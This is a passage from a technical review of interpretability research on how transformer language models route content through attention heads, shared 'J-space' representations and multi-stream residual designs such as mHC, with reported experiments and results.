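In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same phenomenon in language models. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of small units that each write in only one dimension. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 could be active at any token. About 25% of the learned units corresponded to operations that spanned several of the original heads. One unit continues repeated sequences specifically when the next word is "you", and two induction heads in the same layer contribute to it almost equally.

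Many units can come from the same head, so the remaining 75% is not evidence that one head equals one channel. He et al. cite successor heads as an example, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". These heads also help with acronyms, plain copying and number comparisons.

Their arithmetic example shows how separate messages can form a single content. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. We could count three contents, one per unit, but a component that uses the number has to combine them, so the number is a joint message even if each unit writes in its own direction.

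Groups of units in the replacement layers share their query and key weights, so the units are not fully independent, and most of them are inactive. The number of units is also a design choice, so it doesn't measure how many operations a layer performs.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether operations need several heads. They trained replacement layers with 100,000 features for an 18-layer model. Each feature moved between positions according to its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked words that seemed unrelated.

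In principle, the first version had to do at least as well as the second, because it can do everything the second can. The evidence therefore lies in the size of the gap, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence for attention superposition. They also found signs that operations extend across layers. A single set of features for the values in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate sets with the same error. If operations do extend across layers, adding up the heads of one layer may still give only part of a message.

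Several heads can also carry the same content. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes a group of heads that all raise the scores of words such as "basket" and "NBA" when a basketball feature is active. The same heads raise the scores of baseball words for a baseball feature and tennis words for a tennis feature, so each head contributes to several contents over many prompts.

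### Independent contents carried by shared heads

Nobody has a list of what the heads in a language model should be carrying. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by training small transformers on artificial sequences. Five parallel processes each produced one of three or four symbols at every step. The researchers combined the five symbols into one of 432 possible tokens, so nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts.

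To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to track what each process is likely to do next. Two numbers are enough for each process, so tracking the five separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained models tracked the processes separately. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, where tracking combinations would have required 135, and the processes occupied orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. The main models' residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but the result was similar with 480.

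The models seem biased towards representing processes separately. Shai and colleagues also trained models on processes that were not quite independent, so tracking them separately lost some accuracy. These models still learned separate subspaces first and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

This is close to an ideal case for the parallel-broadcast view, because the stream holds five independent contents in five separate subspaces. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that heads in transformers trained on processes of this type need not divide along the same lines: a head may specialise in one process, several heads may combine to handle one process, or one head may contribute to several. It attributes the outcome to the mathematical properties of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

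This is because correct prediction constrains only the heads' total contribution to each subspace. Suppose a model tracks two processes, A and B, using two heads that each attend to two earlier positions. The update for A must take 80% from the nearer position and 20% from the farther one, while the update for B must take 40% from the nearer and 60% from the farther. In the table, a multiplier is the factor by which a head's OV matrix scales one subspace's content when copying it.

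| Arrangement | Head | Attention (nearer / farther) | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the mixed arrangement, A's total weight on the nearer position is 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8, and its weight on the farther one is 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. These are exactly the weights A requires, and B's totals are correct too. But neither head attends in the proportions that either process needs, so someone studying the attention patterns one head at a time would probably find them uninterpretable.

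*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure for such cases, effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV matrices do to a given subspace. In our example, this corresponds to multiplying each head's attention by its multiplier and adding the results, as we did for A. The result is the same for both arrangements. A later component that reads A's subspace also receives the same vector in both, so its input doesn't determine which head sent the message.

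### Parameter components that span heads

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the four-layer model from Section 4. They split its weights into parts that each read one direction and write one direction, and a single part can span several heads. Their method trains the parts so that only a few matter for any input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output, even when the combination is chosen during training to do as much damage as possible.

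In the layer studied most closely, this produced 15 query parts, 48 key parts, 226 value parts and 97 output parts. No query or key part was confined to one head. Having some weight in several heads is only weak evidence that a part does anything useful in all of them. The removal experiment in Section 4 gives stronger evidence, because removing one query part reduced attention to recent tokens in many heads at once.

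That query part combines with one key part to direct attention to recent tokens, and with another to direct it to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. The head that attends most to the previous token takes part in both, with about 60% of its attention on that token and some of the rest on boundaries. Whatever it copies from the two places passes through the same value and output matrices.

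The evidence about overlap is also weak for this second behaviour. The heads read information about boundaries from subspaces that are not very similar, but write it to subspaces that are somewhat more similar than random ones. If this is reliable, the heads read different information about the last boundary and write it to partly shared directions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace which later components use this information.

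They avoid calling these results attention superposition because they reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads involved. Spreading a computation over several heads does not by itself imply that a layer does this.

Some operations stay mostly within one head. In the same layer, a query part that helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is" has most of its weight in one head and a smaller share in a second. Induction heads are also fairly stable units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the sets of components that Pythia models use to copy text from different frequency bands. The sets differed between bands, but every induction head in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m appeared in all of them. A head can therefore be a sensible unit for describing a mechanism, but it may still send more than one message, and the unit for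 "you" shows that several induction heads can share a message.

### Counting subspaces instead of heads

These results remove the simplest argument for parallel broadcasts, that each head sends its own message. If one message can require several heads and one head can carry several messages, a layer with 12 heads could be sending three messages or 30. Section 3 reached a similar conclusion by splitting a head in two in theory, but here the one-to-one pattern fails in trained models without any such change.

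The mixed arrangement gives the single-broadcast view some support. The correct update for A doesn't exist until the two heads' outputs are added, so the sum is a message that neither head sent. This is a closer analogy to a coalition than the fact that every head writes to the same vector. However, the addition produces separate joint messages for A and B, which supports one message per subspace rather than one for the whole stream.

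A defender of parallel broadcasts can therefore count subspaces. In the models that Shai and colleagues trained, there would be five, however many heads the model has. We can't easily do the same for a language model. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features that use the same combination of heads, thinking they might find many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for general copying. Instead, group sizes formed a smooth continuum, with no natural number of dimensions for an attention operation.

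One workable rule is to treat two directions as one channel if a reader needs both to identify the content. By this rule, the three dimensions of the list channel form a single channel, because an item's position depends on all three. The subspaces of two independent processes form two channels, because a reader can identify the state of one without the other. Real contents will often fall between these cases, as when two facts about a passage are distinct but usually occur together.

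The point-to-point view is largely unaffected, because it never depended on heads being the units. The inhibition channel, with a handful of writers and a few known readers, is a good example of what this view predicts. But the channel serves more than one task. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. A channel with few readers can therefore serve many tasks, so we can't infer the number of readers from the variety of tasks.

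The word "broadcasting" in this literature can also be misleading. He et al. use it for units in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to keywords on a topic, such as the presidency, from all the later tokens in a sentence. These units make the topic available at many positions, but that doesn't show how many components use it at each one. Similarly, in the artificial models, the unembedding must draw on all five subspaces to predict a token that combines five symbols, but it is only one component, so this doesn't show that many components read each subspace.

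## Do heads and neurons share a common format inside the stream?

Content can reach many components only if they respond to the same directions in the stream. The inhibition channel in Section 5 needs to reach only a few heads, so any directions would work as long as those heads have matching weights.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why training might also produce a shared format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the concept of basketball before it has any particular use for the concept. Other players' names lead to the same concept, and later components may need it to name the sport or to predict that a news article will mention a stadium. Using one direction for basketball is simpler than using a separate direction for every pair of writer and reader. But if only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads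 it, the two may use a private direction. On this argument, we should expect a transformer to have both shared and private codes.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a shared format, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with representations the model could put into words and then tested how widely the model uses them.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the stream at each layer. Adding to the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text, on average across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues compute these directions in four steps:

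1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer l and a position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number of the stream there would change each number of the final stream, at position t and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix Jₗ for each layer.
4. Multiply the unembedding matrix W_U by Jₗ. Each row of the result is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

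If xₗ(t) is the stream at layer l and x_L(t′) is the final stream, the matrix is

Jₗ = E[∂x_L(t′) / ∂xₗ(t)], with t′ ≥ t

where E is the average in step 3. To find out which words a given stream vector disposes the model to say, they calculate

lens(xₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗxₗ))

and rank the tokens by score. Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding.

The averaging separates general tendencies from effects that depend on one context. Suppose that in three texts, a push along direction A raises the score of "spider" by 1, 2 and 3, while a push along direction B changes it by +6, −4 and −2. B has the largest effect in the first text, but its effects average to 0, so it adds nothing to the lens's vector for "spider". A's effects average to 2, so A contributes to that vector.

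An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to activations from intermediate layers, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the output. The logit lens and the J-lens agree in the last layers, but the J-lens recovers recognisable concepts in earlier layers where the logit lens mostly returns word fragments.

The concepts the J-lens finds can also affect the answer. When Claude is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" is among its top J-lens words at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the stream for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

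### A set of combinations

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. They limit the number because in practice only a few of the vectors are strongly active at once. If every combination were allowed, the J-space would include every possible activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions and the J-lens vectors can therefore span the whole stream.

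The J-space is not a linear subspace. In a two-dimensional stream with J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), where only one can be active at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1), which a subspace would have to contain. With a limit of 25 vectors, the J-space is a union of an enormous number of 25-dimensional cones, and the sum of two points in it may need 50 vectors.

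A head's write subspace, by contrast, is a fixed set of dimensions that contains the sum of any two of its vectors. The J-space is therefore not another channel of the kind we counted in Section 4. In the layers where it has meaningful content, its vectors spread over most of the stream's dimensions, so a single head can carry only part of it. The J-space is more like a vocabulary, which determines how a piece of content is encoded but not how many pieces can be present together.

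The vocabulary also changes with depth. J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and become next-token predictions in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the depth, the workspace layers. Across these layers, the angles between the vectors stay similar. That alone doesn't show that a late layer can read an early layer's code, because rotating all the vectors together would preserve every angle.

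There is better evidence that part of the code stays fixed. By about 58% of the way through the model, J-lens vectors have an average cosine of around 0.7 with the corresponding rows of the unembedding, which are the same for every layer. Since 0.7² is 0.49, roughly half of a typical vector's squared length lies along a direction that doesn't change between layers, though the rest may.

### Which components read the J-space

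To test whether MLPs respond to this format, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output, defining the gain for random directions as 1. J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 before the workspace layers, rising to about 10 within them. The directions that neurons in the preceding layer write to had a gain near 1 throughout, so the MLP doesn't amplify a direction just because a neuron writes to it.

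The method may explain part of this result. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, and such directions may well have larger effects on the layers in between. As a further check, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large set of features without using the J-lens. They sorted the features by how sharply each one points to a few J-lens words, a measure that doesn't depend directly on the size of the feature's effects. The sharpest features had the highest gain, and the least sharp half had a gain near 1.

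A large response could still come from a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took six groups of 2,000 feature directions, sorted in the same way, and for each neuron found the direction that best matched its input weights. At the peak, in the early workspace layers, 42% of neurons had their best match in the most J-space-like group and 6% had it in the least J-space-like group. Each group would get 17% by chance.

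This shows that many neurons read the format, but it doesn't show that many neurons read each piece of content. If the 42% were divided evenly among 2,000 directions, each direction would be the best match for only about one neuron in 4,800. Neurons also respond to directions other than their best match, so the actual number of neurons reading each direction is larger. A second measure, the total strength of each direction's unusually strong connections, was also above chance for J-lens vectors, but a few very strong connections could produce a high total.

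Neurons' input weights match the J-space best in the early workspace layers, and their output weights match it best in the late ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many components read the J-space as soon as it forms, and that components write to it most often in the layers where the model prepares its output.

Behavioural evidence fills part of the gap. The researchers replaced the vector for one argument, such as France, with the vector for another, such as China, in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent. When this worked, the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers, which the model may represent in some other way. If the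 format worked equally well for every concept, the results should have been more even.

### The heads that relay it

Attention heads can carry J-space content from one token position to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how strongly its OV matrix copies J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on whether the output for each vector is closer to the original than to the other J-lens vectors, so that "France" does not become "China". They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers broadcast heads.

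Picking the best 1% of heads will always produce some impressive ones, so the comparison needs controls. The researchers repeated the selection for several other sets of directions, including neurons' output directions and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The rotated vectors have the same lengths and the same angles between them as the originals, but they point in different directions in the stream. Heads chosen for the J-lens vectors clearly outscored those chosen for the controls on both properties.

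They then switched off the broadcast heads and, for comparison, random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measurement | No heads removed | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Rate at which the model reports an injected concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |
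| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The first row is the least surprising, because the researchers chose these heads because they copy J-lens vectors. The second row is stronger evidence. For that test, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added a J-lens vector such as "lightning" to the stream during the user's message, and later asked what it had detected. The model's ability to answer depended almost entirely on the broadcast heads, but removing them rarely changed its next-token predictions on ordinary text.

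The broadcast heads are a small minority and are mostly in the first half of the workspace layers, unlike the heads with many readers in GPT-2 small, which are in early layers. J-lens vectors score high on a measure of how unevenly the next layer's heads pick up a direction through their values, so certain heads carry these vectors much more strongly than others. J-space content therefore moves between positions mainly through specialised heads.

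The vectors' connections to queries and keys are weaker, though still above chance. Wang found the opposite pattern in older models, where later heads used earlier heads' outputs more to choose positions than as content to copy. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that J-space content is not typical of what heads write.

This evidence favours a shared format over purely private codes, but it doesn't replace the test proposed in Section 3, which would change one piece of content and count the heads and neurons whose outputs change.

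### How many contents fit

A shared format could carry one piece of content or several at once. To count the active J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to an approximation of each activation until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The median count in the workspace layers was about 25. These vectors explained less than 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions would.

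But 25 vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate contents. After the model had read only the word "shark", its top J-lens words included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the top 25 J-lens words in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, however long the list became. In a single layer, one or two were present.

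When the words all came from one category, however, the J-space held words the model had not yet read. After the model had read a few animals from a list of 80, nearly all 80 were present. This suggests that the J-space held the category "animals", which many words expressed. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated after a single colour, and most of the animals dropped out.

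This looks like the displacement that the single-broadcast view predicts. But ranks are relative, so a rise in colour words pushes animal words down the list even if the animal directions are as strong as before. The main pattern did not depend on the choice of cut-off, but measuring the strength of the directions would be a better test.

Each comma also has its own stream. After the switch to colours, the later stream contains less about animals, but the earlier streams are unchanged and attention can still read from them. The limit applies to each position separately, so the model as a whole can hold much more.

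### When contents compete

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the dual-task test from Section 3. They asked the model to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things, and checked whether both were among the top ten J-lens words at the same token. When the two things were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, one was present at 46% of the tokens where the other was, compared with 53% in the control, so the two concepts hardly affected each other.

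The result changed when the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and also work out 3² − 2. Fruit and the answer were then present at the same token only 9% of the time, against 29% in the control. In one example, fruit was present at the "ook" of "crookedly" and the answer at the following "on". The answer still reached the top five at least once in 72% of responses, compared with 95% when the model only had to do the arithmetic.

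Normalisation weakens everything in the stream by the same factor, so it can't easily explain why the J-space can hold two simple concepts at one position, while arithmetic tends to take over the position and exclude other concepts. The conflict seems to come from the computation itself. The model then divides the work between positions, which is closer to taking turns than to broadcasting in parallel.

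Ambiguous inputs produced the clearest competition. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, and varied the proportions from all one to all the other. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some intermediate mixture. With an even mixture, most prompts produced a clear choice, and the chosen country varied by prompt.

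The result resembles the way people see the Necker cube. But the sharp choice also appears in the rest of the activation a few layers later, so it is not specific to the J-space. The test also uses two contents that can't both be right, since the sentence can name only one country. The result supports Baars's claim that inconsistent messages exclude each other, while the test with fruit and farm animals suggests that compatible messages can coexist.

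### One state of mind?

Dehaene and Naccache made the "state of mind" suggestion from Section 3 in a first draft, where they noted that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Because of the list results, they later added that the J-space contains only a few coherent ideas, which change abruptly with the topic. They still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

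This reading is convincing for the animals, since a category and its members are hardly separate contents. It is less convincing for the fruit and the farm animals, which were unrelated to each other and to the sentence the model was copying. A defender could say that the instruction joins them into one task, but if any contents that are active together count as one state, no experiment could find two states.

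A more useful criterion is whether later components can use the contents separately. Replacing France with China changes the country but leaves the question about its capital intact, so the model keeps at least some of its contents apart. But we can imagine a red car as blue and still have one image in mind. Being able to edit contents separately shows that a state has parts, which global workspace theory allows even for a single broadcast.

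The remaining disagreement is about whether fruit and farm animals form one coherent state. Calling them one state has some explanatory value if they influence each other's later effects. If they don't, it is simpler to describe them as two broadcasts in a shared format. The rate at which they share tokens favours the second description, but it measures only whether they are present together, not what happens to them afterwards.

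### Missing modules and missing loops

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the two gaps from Section 1: they have not found clearly separate modules, and the broadcast they describe has no feedback loops.

If we can't identify the modules, we can't say what share of them a piece of content reaches. The best reply is that broadcast needs specialised processes with some independence, and these may exist without clear boundaries. For example, the researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed length, and it continued the text with line breaks in about the right place, although no line length appeared in its J-space. When they asked for the length, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. This shows that the same information takes separate routes, but not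 that there is a set of modules that receive it.

The missing loops matter because, in the brain, recurrent activity sustains a content and suppresses its rivals. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a feedforward network can reproduce as many steps of a recurrent one as it has layers. In the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Claude Opus 4.5's J-lens readings at successively later layers. For longer calculations, a model can write out intermediate results and read them back. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points may reduce the difference. The model still can't hold a thought indefinitely without writing anything.

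In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Izak Tait concludes that the J-space is not a workspace of any kind because a transformer lacks the necessary loops. In his account, a global workspace must repeatedly select one packet of information from competing parallel units and broadcast it back to them. A transformer only sends information forwards, and it has a separate J-space between each layer and the next instead of a single one above them all. Tait thinks "working memory" is a better name, because the J-space keeps information stable while the layers process it.

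Tait is right about the return path, and the changing J-lens vectors partly support his point about separate spaces. But he is wrong that standard transformers have no parallel processing, since the heads in a layer work in parallel. The term "working memory" leaves out some of the evidence, because it suggests a passive store. A passive store would not explain why some relay heads specialise in its contents, or why MLPs respond to those contents ten times as strongly as to random directions.

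Much of the disagreement is about the name. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also calls the J-space a working memory, finds the evidence for it compelling and takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. The name does little to settle our question, because if a working memory holds two items and many components can read each of them, we still have to decide whether that is one broadcast or two.

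### Replications in open models

Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. The reviewer and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 texts to compute the lens. According to the review, the main claims held, with mixed results in detail:

- The J-lens found hidden intermediate concepts in multilingual and misspelled prompts.
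- Exchanging J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something changed the J-space with moderate success.
- The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of one clear block.
- In questions that need an intermediate fact, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy.
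- The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of errors in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

If the second or third band is real, it would be harder to say that the whole middle of the model uses one format. The experiments on relay heads, word lists and ambiguous inputs matter more for counting broadcasts, but they haven't been replicated, so their evidence still comes only from Claude.

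Others can now test them with public tools. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an interactive web tool, covers eleven models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, applies it to the spider question in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. This shows that the lens can find an intermediate concept in that model, but not that the concept has many readers.

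Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a less developed workspace or none at all. This matters here because most of the measurements in Sections 4 and 5 come from small models. A model like GPT-2 small might rely mainly on private channels, while a larger one might add a shared format.

### The other 90% of the variance

More than 90% of the variance in the stream lies outside the J-space. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the dimensions, and that variance doesn't measure information. A small component can have a large effect if many later weights respond to it.

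Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in one experiment and 10–15% in the other. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately.

| What they exchanged | Model names the new concept (among its top five answers) | Answer to a two-step question follows the new concept |
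|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder affected the answer mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. When the researchers prevented that, its effect nearly disappeared. The model therefore relies mostly on the small part inside the J-space to report a concept and reason with it.

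The part of the stream outside the J-space matters for other tasks. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. Deleting them over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and do multiple-choice tests about as well as before. Excluding features that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% of the sparse autoencoder's features were J-space features. Features outside the J-space include ones for the variable in a countdown loop and the first digit of a page range in a citation.

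Such features are good candidates for point-to-point messages, since few components should need them. The low gain of ordinary neurons' output directions fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a gain near 1 is compatible with one strong reader, many weak ones or none.

Some of the remainder could also be a broadcast that the J-lens can't detect. The lens finds only contents that make particular tokens more likely, so it would miss widely read content that the model never puts into words. A token's position in the text may be an example, although Section 4 found no sign that the model selects it. The lens also can't fully show concepts without a one-token name, such as "blackmail", which appears only as "black".

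To reduce this second gap, Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model to describe activations in short phrases. The phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with the 10% for single tokens. The shared format may therefore be larger than the J-space. We don't know how much of the rest consists of private messages, because nobody has counted how many heads and neurons read each feature outside the J-space.

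## What changes when a model has several streams or a built-in workspace?

The models discussed so far keep one residual stream per token position and add every component's output to it. Other designs reserve separate space for each component, keep several streams, or make components compete for a workspace. Comparing these designs with an ordinary transformer helps show which of the transformer's properties come from adding the outputs together.

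### Giving every head its own dimensions

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer that can be converted into a readable Python program after training. Its stream consists of named variables, each with its own block of dimensions. A head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and appends its result to the stream as a new variable. On the small tasks they tried, such as sorting and finding names in text, these models performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

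The drawback is that the stream, which starts with two variables (the token and its position), gets wider with every head. If each variable takes k dimensions, a model with L layers of H heads ends with (2 + L × H) × k dimensions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so with k = 64 its stream would need 9,344 dimensions instead of 768.

Appending looks very different from adding, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to padding each output with zeros and then adding. Suppose the stream holds (4, 7) and two heads produce (3, 1) and (2, 5). Appending gives (4, 7, 3, 1, 2, 5), and so does this sum:

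(4, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5)

An ordinary transformer with a wide enough stream can therefore do the same thing if each head's output matrix is zero outside the rows for that head's reserved dimensions.

A model that stores messages separately can also imitate one that adds them. Leaving normalisation aside, an ordinary component g reads V_g(x + O₁r₁ + O₂r₂). If the model stored the three vectors side by side, a component with the matrix [V_g V_g V_g] would compute the same result, so separate storage doesn't stop a reader from merging messages. Friedman and colleagues prevent this with an additional rule that a head must choose a single variable for each of its inputs. Whether messages stay separate depends on the stream's width and the readers' weights, not just on whether the model adds them.

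A separate variable can carry a private message instead of a broadcast. In one of the example programs, the first head copies the previous token into a new variable, and the second uses that variable to work as an induction head. No other head reads it, so it is a private message by the standards of Section 3. The architecture also allows many heads to read the same variable, which would make it a better candidate for a broadcast. According to *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the final classifier still sums all the variables' contributions to each possible answer.

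*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses reserved subspaces in a mathematical construction of a transformer that executes a computer program. For every instruction, a group of heads fetches the data that the instruction would need and writes it to the group's own subspace. The groups work in parallel, and an MLP then copies the current instruction's data into shared slots, where the next steps read it. The construction shows that a single additive stream can carry many messages in separate subspaces and one selected message in shared slots. Nobody trained this model, so it doesn't show what real models do.

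### Several streams in parallel

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with n streams of the same width, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe the update at each attention layer or MLP with a formula that we can write as

X′ = MX + bF(aX)

X is a matrix with one stream per row, and F is the attention layer or MLP. The n numbers in a determine how much F reads from each stream, and the n numbers in b determine how much of its output goes to each. The n × n matrix M mixes the streams. The model computes these weights partly from the current contents of the streams, so they vary between tokens. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary x + F(x).

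For example, suppose there are two streams, (4, 0) and (0, 2).

1. The read weights are 0.5 and 1, so F receives 0.5 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (2, 2).
2. F outputs (1, 1), and the write weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the streams receive (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5).
3. M keeps 90% of each old stream and takes 10% from the other, which gives (3.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 1.8).
4. The new streams are the totals, (5.1, 1.7) and (0.9, 2.3).

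If F is an attention layer, all its heads compute from the same blended vector, (2, 2), and the layer adds their outputs before distributing the total. Hyper-connections therefore don't give each head its own stream.

The extra streams can help keep messages from different layers separate. If two layers of an ordinary transformer write different messages along the same direction, the messages are added together. With hyper-connections, the layers can write them to different streams, and a later layer can read mostly from one stream. This makes parallel broadcasts easier but doesn't guarantee them.

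The original version was unstable in large models because the mixing matrices multiply together across layers. Xie and colleagues found that in a 27-billion-parameter model, the combined matrices could amplify a signal almost 3,000 times. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices with no negative entries and with every row and column adding up to 1. Each stream then becomes a weighted average of the old ones before F's output is added. This reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6 times. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time and achieved a lower training loss than a single stream.

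Averaging also makes the streams more alike. The 90/10 mixing in the example shrinks the difference between the two streams by a fifth, so about 11% of it would remain after ten such steps, not counting new writes. Strong mixing would push the streams towards being identical. They can stay different if M is the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged.

Several large models now use such designs instead of a single residual stream. DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues developed mHC, uses it in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The weights of both are public. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four streams and a modified form of mHC. According to *GHC* (2026), a simpler variant with no mixing between streams performs about as well as mHC and is more efficient, and several recent language models use it,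 including work by Tencent's Hy team.

### Do the streams carry different things?

The best evidence so far comes from small models and suggests that models often learn to use mainly one of their streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) examines language models with four streams and a more efficient form of mHC. One stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. From layer 4 onwards, it also held most of the interpretable features the researchers identified.

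The researchers suggest that one stream dominates because all four start as identical copies. If one gains a small advantage, it grows larger, contributes more to what later layers read, and so receives more of their output. When the researchers let the model scale each starting copy differently, the dominance weakened and the model predicted text better. The dominance therefore seems to be partly a side effect of how training starts, and a different setup might produce more specialised streams.

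Mixing between streams was also weak after the first layers. Alimaskina and colleagues trained versions with five out of six mixing matrices fixed to the identity. On the main validation text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) changed from 26.22 to 25.93 in a medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in a larger one. The larger model did noticeably worse on one other dataset. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 43-layer model, whose mixing matrices stayed close to the identity in layers 22 to 42.

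Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested what the streams contribute in an mHC model with 781 million parameters. They set two of its four streams (numbered 0 to 3) to zero, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and then restored one of the two. After streams 0 and 2 were removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. After streams 1 and 3 were removed, restoring stream 1 undid 67%, and restoring stream 3 undid 82%. They found no pair in which both streams were necessary but neither was useful alone.

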